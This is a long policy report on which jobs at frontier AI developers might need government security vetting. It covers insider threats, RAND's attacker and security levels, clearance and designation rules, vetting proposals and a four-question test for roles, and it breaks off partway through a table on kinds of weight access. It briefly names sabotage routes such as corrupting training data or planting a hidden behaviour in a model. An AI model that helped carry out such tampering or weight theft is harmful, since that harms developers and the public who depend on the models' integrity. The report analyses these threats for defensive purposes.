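# Which roles at a frontier AI developer would need government vetting

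## What would government vetting check, and what would it protect?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They hold things that foreign intelligence services would want. In government vetting, a government, alone or with an employer, investigates a person and decides whether they are trustworthy. Civil servants and defence contractors routinely go through it. Several proposals would extend it to some people who work at frontier AI developers, though they disagree about which people.

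Two criminal cases explain some of the interest in vetting. In January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that an OpenAI engineer lost his job in early October after his arrest. Prosecutors allege that he hid a customised audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The first case involved documents and the second, if the allegation is true, an attempt to record conversations; neither account involves a stolen model.

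### What an insider could take or break

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run or alter the model. The American policy research organisation RAND singled out weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* because everything that goes into training ends up in them. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models now. A thief avoids the training costs but still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The developer's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy.

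Algorithmic insights are unpublished techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build: a new architecture, for example, or a way of cleaning training data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) illustrates their value by noting that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model he trains afterwards. To benefit from the insight, though, he needs the chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them.

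The two assets can also leak in different ways. Weights run to terabytes, so a security team can at least look for a large unexplained transfer. An insight may fit into a few sentences, and participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held thought that even the transformer's attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

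An insider is a person who uses authorised access to do harm, knowingly or not. The harm can take three forms:

- Theft: the insider copies weights, code or documents.
- Sabotage: the insider damages the asset and leaves it in place, for example by corrupting training data or planting a hidden behaviour in a model. A proposal for a national AI security programme from IFP, a Washington think tank, lists malicious modification alongside theft and sabotage.
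- Disclosure: the insider tells an outsider something, or lets it slip.

Vetting does much less to prevent accidental leaks than deliberate ones. The workshop experts ranked human intelligence (recruiting people, or getting them to talk) as the top threat, and much of their concern was about employees who reveal information in casual conversation or conference talks. This is the judgement of twenty experts, not a count of incidents, but it is plausible. A loyal but talkative researcher would pass any investigation, so the remedies for accidental leaks are training and tighter limits on who knows what.

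### Which attackers the levels have in mind

RAND sorted attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each, originally called SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed these weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel set for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5.

| Attacker | Rough ceiling for one operation | Matching level for weights |
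|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | WSL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | WSL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | WSL3 can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
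| OC4, leading state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources | WSL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5, the top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | WSL5 could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions |

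The assurance is weaker at the highest levels. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach WSL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. A developer can aim for different levels for different assets, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

Insiders first appear on RAND's scale at OC3, where RAND groups them with crime syndicates only because the two cost about as much to defend against. The insider at that level is someone like a disgruntled employee with few resources. But the scale is cumulative, so a state at OC4 or OC5 can have insiders too, and RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among the routes to the weights. An insider working for a state may have money and professional support.

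This difference affects who should do the checking. Some insider crimes follow a visible pattern of disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues, according to federal guidance reproduced in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). That document is a first draft of what WSL5 would take in practice, from a non-profit task force that works with security staff from AI developers. An employer will notice a grudge well before any government does, but is less likely to notice a link to a foreign intelligence service, because the employee will deliberately hide it.

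### Three checks that are easy to confuse

An employer starts its own background checks and usually pays a screening firm to look into things like criminal records and past jobs. The employer then judges the results itself, without any government assessment of the person.

A public trust determination is a US agency's decision about someone who will work for the government or on its behalf. It concerns jobs that involve no classified information but in which bad judgement or misconduct could hurt government operations or public confidence. The hiring agency looks at character, conduct and reliability, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues. This is an interesting precedent for AI developers because it shows that a government can vet people closely even when no state secrets are involved.

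A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage a leak could do to national security. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire. The agency runs database checks, and an investigator then verifies the answers and may interview the applicant and people who know them. A government adjudicator decides under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which apply across agencies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the factors include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Some agencies add a polygraph or a psychological examination. Because each agency judges risk against its own mission, one may accept an applicant's history that another would not.

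An applicant for a clearance needs a sponsor. An agency can sponsor anyone whose official duties require classified information, and a contractor that already holds a clearance can do the same for its own staff. A researcher who trains a commercial model has no such duties and therefore no sponsor, so a developer could not get its weights team cleared just by applying.

Someone who passes vetting must also have a need-to-know, meaning a validated, work-related reason to see the particular information. Walsh and colleagues list three conditions for access: the person is eligible, the sponsoring agency grants the clearance, and the need-to-know exists. At an AI developer, vetting would determine who may hold a sensitive role, but the company would still have to decide who needs the weights and prevent everyone else from accessing them, vetted or not.

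Developers already have tools to reduce insider threats. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the large developers. Its brief *Foundational Security Practices* recommends that firms give each person the least access the job allows, require two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks, log what people do, and train them to notice insider threats. It does not recommend background checks, by government or anyone else.

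### What a government can look up, and what an employer may not

The initial screening for a federal job or clearance already includes checks of federal financial and law enforcement databases. After approval, the person enters continuous vetting, an automated system that keeps checking for signs of risk. According to Walsh and colleagues, it covers terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and information specific to the agency. PolicyRisk's summary of the statute behind such reviews adds social media and terrorist and criminal watchlists. An employer can buy a credit report or read someone's posts, but it has no lawful access to most of the rest.

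The largest gap in commercial background checks is their lack of access to intelligence files. A security service may know that a consultancy paying a researcher on the side is a front, or that an applicant's old classmate now recruits for a foreign ministry. Neither fact will show up in a commercial search. The government may not know these things either, so the value of a clean result depends on how complete its files are. An initial check also can't detect an approach that a foreign service makes two years after hiring, which is the argument for continuous vetting.

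State law further limits private vetting. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies. An employer that uses a third party's investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written authorisation and let the person request a copy. Background checks remain legal, but these rules undermine checks whose subject should not find out what the investigator suspects. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Act can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all. Just Security reports his testimony but doesn't say how many checks companies have dropped because of the Act, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

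As a workaround, Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the inquiry, keep the findings and send the company only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI roles. The first option would probably work for counterintelligence, but the employee would lose a chance to see the report and correct it. Walsh and colleagues note that people who fail federal vetting may have a right to appeal. An engineer who loses a job because of unexplained government advice would need a similar right.

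Statutes also limit monitoring after hiring. Thiergart and colleagues name three among their open questions: ICRAA again; the California Privacy Rights Act, which gives people rights over the personal data a company holds on them; and the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts how companies collect data such as fingerprints and face scans. They don't work out which of their monitoring measures these laws would block.

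Their draft does show how much vetting a company might do without the government. Every employee would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government gives to clearance applicants, but relying on sources a private firm can lawfully use. Staff in the most sensitive positions and their references would also sit for interviews. The draft calls the result a "clearance", which is confusing because no government is involved.

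Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this would be enough against the strongest attackers. They describe private vetting as inherently limited, and they name classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal authority as ways a government might get involved. One of their reasons for requiring two people to approve sensitive operations is that private vetting may miss someone. It seems right to assume that government vetting may miss someone too.

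### The law in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no US law appears to require government vetting of AI company staff who do no classified work, though the evidence is indirect. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urged Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision, which suggests the law does not already do so. Earlier that month, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described the technology industry as "largely entrusted to police itself", though it was about testing models, not vetting personnel. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers vetting assistance, but only to companies that want it.

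Export control comes closest to requiring government vetting. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, and may need a licence. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials review briefly to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere.

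On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The controls were useless for identifying untrustworthy people because they were based on citizenship. They applied to a French researcher with a spotless record but not to an American paid by a foreign intelligence service.

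Two things could make this account out of date. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of a new federal process for advanced AI remained confidential, so there may be undisclosed terms about staff. Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that AI will top the agenda in January and that frontier developers will face closer scrutiny. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, are more cautious and call the shape of any effort unclear.

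A vetting law would also need to specify who oversees the vetting. Under the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the government's personnel office oversees suitability decisions and the Director of National Intelligence oversees security vetting. Both systems are designed for people who work for the government or on its behalf. Congress would have to choose a sponsor for engineers at private companies with no government contract.

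## Which roles do existing proposals name?

At least six proposals since 2024 would have governments vet staff at frontier AI developers, or help the developers vet them. Few list jobs. Most describe people by what they can access, and one just uses the word "personnel".

The oldest proposal is *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) plans a government-backed effort to build AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) sets out the IFP programme mentioned earlier and is by Nevo, who was also the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on weights. Arnold (2025) wrote *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* for the defence magazine War on the Rocks.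 *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks 68 possible security projects, including government background checks. The sixth proposal is the Just Security article on foreign staff.

| Proposal | Date | People named | Who would vet them | Voluntary or required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | All research staff; data-centre staff | Government | Required; he expects the government to impose it eventually |
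| Harris and Harris | April 2025 | "Any personnel working on the project"; data-centre contractors | Private firms, with government certification | Required for anyone who joins the project |
| Nevo | 2025 | Staff "with access to sensitive systems"; "key industry personnel"; anyone entering a top-security data centre | Two federal security agencies would design the screening; he doesn't specify who would run it | Left open |
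| Arnold | August 2025 | "Personnel" at developers of high-risk models | Federal government | Required |
| Gekker and colleagues | July 2026 | Employees and contractors who handle weights, training data, code, new techniques or research with national security implications | Government, or developers with government support | Mixed: government support, plus criteria for which firms must comply |
| Just Security | July 2026 | Foreign staff, in three tiers of access | Developers, with government help | Voluntary, though some releases of technology still need an export licence |

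These six opinions are not independent. Nevo is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Arnold takes much of his evidence of weak security from Harris and Harris, who start from Aschenbrenner's forecast.

### Proposals that would vet nearly everyone

Aschenbrenner wanted all research staff to work in SCIFs, which are rooms built to keep classified material from leaking. These staff would hold clearances, take regular integrity tests and have less freedom to leave their jobs. Data-centre staff would need clearances too, even at sites that only run finished models. He acknowledged he was not an expert on clearances.

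Aschenbrenner meant that plan for when China puts its full espionage effort into AI. For the nearer term, he described a much smaller group. He thought thousands of people across the developers had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens at any one developer needed the key implementation details of a given breakthrough. Those dozens could be the vetted group. But he didn't estimate how many breakthroughs a developer has to protect at once, and dozens of people for each could add up to a large share of the research staff.

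Harris and Harris would vet everyone on the project because an expert can pass on a valuable trade secret in a ten-minute conversation. Investigators would ask staff where their families live, cross-check staff travel histories and monitor staff communications. Staff might also have to hand over personal phones and laptops for review.

Harris and Harris would have private firms do the checks and the government certify them, rather than use the government's ordinary clearance process. Their sources told them that Top Secret clearances take too long and that investigators miss a lot, including some county criminal records and some of the government's own data. Missing government data weakens the case for government vetting, since access to that data is its main advantage over a commercial check. The private checks would probably operate under an executive order that also lets developers hire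 and dismiss people based on the results. For foreign researchers, Harris and Harris would expand the Limited Access Authorization, which helps US national laboratories hire from abroad.

They justify this by claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. They cite some public cases, but the broader claim relies heavily on unnamed officials and employees, so outsiders can't check it.

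Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated and make high-risk models state secrets, along with the methods used to build them. He would identify high-risk models by traits such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning. He names no roles, but classification would largely determine them, because anyone who worked with a classified model or method would need a clearance. At a frontier developer, that probably means most of the technical staff. Classification would also give these staff the official need for classified information that they currently lack, so they could be sponsored for a clearance.

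### Proposals that start from access

Just Security gives the clearest description of which checks each role would need. Most foreign employees would face only an immigration status check and a search of government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber abilities, would face a review of their "substantive contacts". The term comes from US arms-export rules and includes regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks. Developers would use the government's clearance criteria to vet them and would continue vetting them after hiring.

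The tiers would work just as well for American staff, but the article is about export control, so it leaves Americans out, as the June order on Anthropic's models does.

Nevo gives two reasons for vetting people. The first is to limit access. He wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to develop screening for staff with access to sensitive systems, and he notes that US nuclear regulation offers a legal precedent. The second is to let people receive information. He wants faster clearances for "key industry personnel" so that the government can share classified warnings with them. These could be quite different groups. For example, the second might include a head of security who never touches the weights and exclude an engineer who copies them between clusters.

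Nevo describes a role most precisely when discussing how to protect staff from outsiders. He suggests that key people who can "unilaterally undermine the security" of important systems may need special protection in future. The same test would be useful for deciding whom to vet, and it is stricter than asking whether someone has access to something sensitive, but Nevo doesn't apply it to vetting.

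Gekker and colleagues call the people they want to vet "sensitive private personnel" in one place and "sensitive AI lab personnel" in another. Their fuller description includes anyone who handles "proprietary codebases", which at a software company means nearly every engineer. If the description excluded code, the group might shrink to a few teams. They suggest several clearance levels but don't assign jobs to them.

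Existing proposals are clearer about what the checks could involve than about which roles need them. Developers could extend the clearance process to researchers in sensitive roles, or borrow parts of it, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. The proposals cite North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Those cases are a good reason to verify every new hire's identity, but they don't show that every new hire needs a clearance-style investigation.

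Some proposals are vaguer still. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) has "personnel security" in a heading, but the text under it discusses only physical and cyber security. The draft SL5 standard is an exception, since it sorts positions into five tiers by what the people in them can access.

### What a rank of 10 means in *AI Security Priorities*

Gekker and colleagues list enhanced government background checks as the tenth most cost-effective of their projects. They began with five interviews and a list of 60 ideas. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added more ideas at a workshop and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. The researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted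 the substantial efforts already under way. The score was:

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The last term divides the credit equally between a new project and the existing ones.

Background checks scored 24.20 for importance and 0.48 for cost-effectiveness. At least fourteen projects scored higher for importance. The most cost-effective project, an online hub of security resources, scored 8.75 for importance and 2.29 for cost-effectiveness. These scores imply that the formula's denominator was about 50 for background checks and about 4 for the hub. The hub ranked first because it was easy and few others were doing it.

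Background checks ranked eleventh. The researchers merged three overlapping projects on information sharing, which freed a place among their priorities. The published top ten for cost-effectiveness omits security audits because they already appear in the top ten for importance.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact position.

There were at most fourteen raters, so one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would have added at least six points to the average, enough to move background checks from eleventh to seventh. The experts also disagreed about this project more than about most others.

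A bigger problem with using the score to decide whom to vet is that it doesn't show which roles participants had in mind. Workshop participants rated a project called "Mechanisms for background checks for sensitive personnel", and the paper's expert authors wrote the fuller description separately. A participant thinking only of the team that handles model weights would have scored the same line as one who imagined vetting the whole company.

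### What Memorandum 11 offers

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security work. Its vetting provision is much milder than most of the proposals. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure advanced AI. That help can include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and running joint exercises that test a company's defences. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also describes the partnerships as an offer to willing companies.

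Small Wars Journal (2026) identifies the responsible officials as the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency, who acts through the agency's AI Security Center. Separately, Government Executive (2026) reports that the FBI and the offices of the national intelligence and cyber directors must build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies to get new models to national security staff faster.

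"Assisting" suggests that the company would run the vetting and the government would support it. None of these accounts defines the term or identifies the jobs that would qualify. The help could range from a quiet search of intelligence files to a full clearance. It is also unclear whether a company would have to act on a bad result, and whether the employee could challenge it.

The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026. By early December no agency or developer appears to have announced a partnership that includes vetting. An unannounced one could exist, since Small Wars Journal's timetable for the memorandum includes an item on sensitive matters that the government has not disclosed.

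### The case against wide coverage

The most serious objection is that wide vetting would drive away the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a talent survey in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. Many of these people would have foreign relatives, travel and bank accounts to explain, and China is recruiting AI researchers. The figures cover the whole field because developers don't publish their own.

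Supporters of vetting accept much of this. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel security can slow research, put off top talent and leave a company dependent on a few cleared people. Harris and Harris concede that falling behind China because of burdensome security would be as bad as falling behind because of theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on how developers protect their internal models, says that proposals that ignore the burden on staff will probably lead to more inertia, and recommends that companies survey their employees before tightening the rules.

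Aschenbrenner argued that a 10 percent slowdown from security measures might hurt one developer against its rivals, but that the country would be better off progressing at 90 percent of the pace and keeping its lead than having everything stolen and keeping no lead. This is a reasonable argument for better security in general, but a weaker one for vetting everyone, because the choice is rarely between full protection and none. If a few hundred people can reach the weights and the main research secrets, vetting them might provide most of the protection, and vetting several thousand more would add delay for a much smaller gain.

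No developer appears to have said publicly which roles it would let a government vet. The closest the companies have come to a collective position is opposing a ban based on nationality. Just Security cites a report in The Information that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry pushback kept the idea out of a June executive order. The companies could still accept individual vetting for a small number of jobs.

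## How do governments decide that a job needs vetting?

Governments require vetting for a job when the work requires access to classified information or when the person doing it could cause serious harm. Most work at a frontier AI developer involves no classified information, so vetting there would depend mainly on the potential for harm.

In the United States, the federal regulation *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), 5 CFR part 1400, defines a national security position as one whose occupant could have "a material adverse effect on the national security" because of the nature of the job. Every job that requires eligibility for classified information qualifies. A job that involves controlling access to an information system also qualifies if the holder's action or neglect could have that effect.

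Agencies rate the job rather than the person in it, a process called position designation. An official estimates how much harm anyone in the job could do, and that rating determines how thoroughly the government investigates whoever fills it.

### From duties to depth of investigation

Federal agencies must use a common method, the Position Designation System, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issue together. OPM's *Position Designation Tool* takes officials through it online. The reasoning runs in this order:

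1. Duties: the official reads the job description and, where necessary, asks managers, the personnel department and the security office for more detail.
2. Possible damage: the official estimates what a holder could do to national security and, separately, what misconduct could do to the "efficiency or integrity" of government service.
3. Levels: possible damage to national security determines the job's sensitivity level. Possible damage to government service determines its risk level, which is low, moderate or high. Jobs at moderate or high risk are public trust positions.
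4. Investigation: the two levels together determine the minimum investigation.

| Sensitivity level | Damage to national security the holder could cause | Classified access that puts a job at this level | Risk level that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncritical-Sensitive | Significant or serious | Confidential or Secret | Moderate, unless the agency chooses high |
| Critical-Sensitive | Exceptionally grave | Top Secret | High |
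| Special-Sensitive | Inestimable | Sensitive Compartmented Information (a category of intelligence material) and some special programmes | High |

A job can reach any of these levels without classified access if the damage it could cause is severe enough. But the definitions of damage are little help in choosing a level. OPM defines "significant or serious" damage as "noteworthy harm" and "exceptionally grave" damage as "extremely serious harm", so two careful officials could easily rate the same job differently.

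The examples in part 1400 are more useful. It lists 21 kinds of Critical-Sensitive position, and at least three resemble jobs at an AI developer:

- People with major responsibility for designing, running or maintaining critical infrastructure who could compromise it "independently without detection".
- People with unlimited access to and control over unclassified information, including a company's proprietary information, if its disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage.
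- Senior managers of key programmes whose compromise could cause the same degree of damage.

If a federal agency held frontier model weights and concluded that their theft could cause exceptionally grave damage, an administrator with unlimited control over the files would be in a Critical-Sensitive position, even if the weights were unclassified. A researcher who could only query the model would probably not be, at least under the wording about unlimited access. The list also includes people who grant security clearances, which suggests that a developer's own vetting staff would need vetting.

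The depth of an investigation depends on more than the secrecy of the work. *Public Trust Positions* (Jones, 2026) reports that the investigation for a high-risk public trust position costs $4,460 in fiscal year 2027, while the one for a Secret clearance costs $455. But Jones notes that the criteria for public trust decisions don't include foreign influence or foreign preference. A developer worried mainly about foreign intelligence services would get an expensive investigation that isn't designed to assess that risk.

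A national security designation is a better model for AI developers than public trust. It can apply to jobs without classified access, and the government must reinvestigate the people in those jobs at least every five years, using a national security questionnaire. If an agency raises a job's sensitivity to a level that needs a deeper investigation, the agency must start one within 14 working days. It must also decide whether the person in the job can keep doing the sensitive work in the meantime. Responsibilities at an AI developer can change with each new model, so its designations would need frequent review.

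These rules don't apply directly to a developer's commercial work. Part 1400 covers federal positions, although agencies may extend it to contractors where the law allows. The risk ratings in the eCFR's *Designation of public trust positions and investigative requirements* (2026) also cover contractors' employees, but only those who work for an agency.

Companies can still use the method. Under PS-2, a control in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, an organisation assigns a risk level to every position, sets screening criteria for the people who fill it and reviews the ratings periodically. The draft SL5 standard's five staff tiers work similarly. PS-2 gives a company a sensible way to rank its jobs, but it doesn't give the company access to government files.

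### Rules for power grids and other private infrastructure

Laws on critical infrastructure are a closer precedent in one respect, because they apply to private companies that do no government work.

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* defines a "critical worker" as someone who meets three conditions. The person must work for the operator as an employee, intern, contractor or subcontractor. Their absence or compromise must be something that could prevent the asset from working properly or significantly damage it. They must also have access to, or control and management of, a critical component. The definition therefore excludes an engineer whose departure would shut down a power station if he has no access to or control over a critical component, as well as a cleaner who has access but couldn't disrupt or significantly damage the station.

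The operator itself assesses who could cause that much damage. It must identify critical-worker roles in its risk management programme, according to *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program (CIRMP)* by AusCheck, the government's background-checking service. A consultation draft from the Department of Home Affairs proposed that AusCheck's vetting cover identity, criminal history and a security assessment by ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence service. This gives a private employer some benefit from intelligence files it could never search itself. The employer must deal with any adverse assessment from ASIO, and AusCheck (2025) reminds operators that employment law still applies when they do.

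These checks were optional at first. Enhanced rules that commenced on 10 June 2026 make them mandatory by 10 June 2028 for critical workers in nine classes of infrastructure, including electricity, gas and water, according to the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre's *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program*. A worker can hold a government security clearance instead. An operator can also give access to someone without a check if it documents the risk and what it is doing about it, according to *Security of Critical Infrastructure* by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth. This exception is meant for people who can't get a check, perhaps because they work overseas or the check is late, rather than for people who fail one.

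The enhanced rules don't cover data storage and processing, probably the class closest to an AI developer's data centre, but operators in that class can still use AusCheck voluntarily.

The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive is weaker, allowing critical companies to request background checks but not requiring them to. Under Article 14, each member state sets the conditions for these requests. The checks can cover people who hold sensitive roles or have direct or remote access to the company's premises, information or control systems, as well as candidates for such jobs. A check must at least confirm the person's identity and look for relevant criminal convictions. Someone with a clean record who was paid by a foreign intelligence service would pass that minimum check. Article 14 doesn't apply to digital infrastructure companies, although member states can impose stricter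 rules on them.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the application of Article 13(5) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2026) encourage companies to list the categories of staff, including contractors, who perform critical functions, and to decide which checks each sensitive role needs. They also recommend separating duties so that nobody can complete a critical, high-risk process alone.

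Both laws are mainly meant to keep essential services running, so they fit AI poorly. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original model working, and it isn't clear that this theft would count as damage to the asset under Australia's definition of a critical worker. A similar law for AI would need to mention theft explicitly.

### A four-question test for any role

The test below was devised for this report, and no government uses it. It considers access and harm, as the existing rules do, but also what other protections the company has and what a government could add.

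1. What can the holder reach, alone or with one colleague?
2. How bad would the harm be, and how reversible?
3. Does another control already prevent it?
4. Could a government check reveal a risk that the employer's check cannot?

A role needs government vetting if its holder could do grave harm that would be hard to reverse, no other control prevents it, and a government check could reveal something useful. If only the last condition fails, the employer should do the checking itself.

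A person's access includes anything they could give themselves permission to reach. Whether someone would need a colleague's help also matters, because many companies use two-person control, a rule that a sensitive action needs two authorised people. Suppose 100 engineers can each copy the weights, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working for a foreign intelligence service. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10 percent, but the chance that at least two do is only about 0.5 percent. The real benefit of requiring two people is probably smaller, because a recruited engineer could recruit or deceive a colleague.

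Harm that requires a colleague's help should count towards vetting a role only if the role contributes something the colleague lacks, such as a second approval. Otherwise every role would need vetting, since any employee could try to bribe an engineer.

Some harms are much easier to reverse than others. A company can restore deleted weights from a backup, but it can't recall a stolen copy. If someone plants a hidden behaviour in a model, the company can retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, but only if it discovers the behaviour.

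The standard for other controls should be strict. A log that shows a theft the next morning doesn't prevent it, and a control that the jobholder can switch off shouldn't count at all. The last question is mostly about hidden links to foreign intelligence.

A hypothetical storage administrator at a frontier developer maintains the systems that hold the model weights and their backups. She never uses the models in her work, so she isn't on the list of people with access to the weights. But she can copy any file on those systems and turn off the logging.

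An employee who can access the company's encrypted model files and also maintains the server that stores the keys could steal every model the company has, alone and irreversibly. The employer can confirm her work history and look for convictions, but it can't search intelligence files for the people she meets abroad, so her role needs government vetting.

Whether she needs vetting could change even if her job title stayed the same. If the company gave the encryption keys to a separate team and blocked her access to them, she could copy only encrypted files. She could still delete files, but the company could restore them from offline backups. It would then be more useful for the government to vet the people who control the keys.

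Suppose a product designer draws the screens for the company's chat app. He can see unreleased features and use a test version of the model through the ordinary interface. He could leak the launch plans and help competitors, but the harm would be modest, so his role doesn't meet the test for vetting. A government check might still reveal something worrying about him, but that alone doesn't justify vetting everyone who does his job.

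The designer's case would be harder to decide if the company let all its employees read its research notes, because he could then take unpublished training methods, as could the recruiters and accountants. Restricting the notes to people who need them would be much better than vetting the whole company.

### Designating too many posts, or too few

If a government designated too many posts, delayed hiring and lost researchers would probably hurt a frontier developer more than the investigation fees. At $4,460 each, investigating 3,000 people would cost about $13.4 million, compared with $1.3 million for 300, and the developer could afford either. A government with a limited number of investigators would also have less time for the people who could do the most harm.

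Designation can also limit federal employees' right to outside review of disciplinary action by bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Private employees generally can't appeal to that board, so they wouldn't lose this right. When the government consulted on the current designation rules, it received 29 written comments, of which 24 opposed the rules and three supported them, according to OPM and ODNI's *Designation of National Security Positions in the Competitive Service, and Related Matters* (2015). People who comment on a rule are not a representative sample, but the opposition suggests that AI staff might object too.

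Designating too few posts leaves someone with dangerous access unvetted. This error is easy to miss because it has no visible effect unless that person does something wrong, and even then a theft may go unnoticed. It can also be permanent, since a company can remove an unnecessary designation later but can't undo the theft of its weights. That is a good reason to designate a role when the possible harm is extreme and the need for vetting is uncertain, but not to designate product designers.

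Whoever decides may lean towards one of these errors. Delays and resignations hurt a developer, so it has a reason to keep the list short. Government officials will get the blame for a theft but won't suffer from slower research, so they have a reason to make the list long. In the US system, agencies designate their own posts, but OPM warns that agencies risk a bad audit or the loss of delegated authority if they ignore the standards. A similar arrangement could work for AI developers. The company would propose the list, since it knows which staff have access to what, and an outside body would check it against the actual permissions on the company's systems.

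## Should everyone with access to model weights be vetted?

Not everyone with access to model weights needs government vetting, because "access" can mean different things. An engineer who copies the weights to a new data centre could steal the model, but a product manager who types questions into an internal version of the chatbot can do little more than a customer. If a law required vetting for anyone with "access to model weights" without defining the phrase, it might cover twenty people or nearly the whole company.

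### Four kinds of access

The four-question test gives a different answer for each kind of access:

| Access | Who needs it | Worst thing one person could do | Government vetting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Engineers who run training systems or set up new data centres | Steal the whole model | Yes |
| Running code on machines that hold the weights | Training researchers; engineers who make models run faster | Steal the model or secretly alter it | Yes, unless other controls stop both |
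| Using a restricted interface | Researchers who fine-tune models; some who study how models work | Change how a copy of the model behaves | Usually not |
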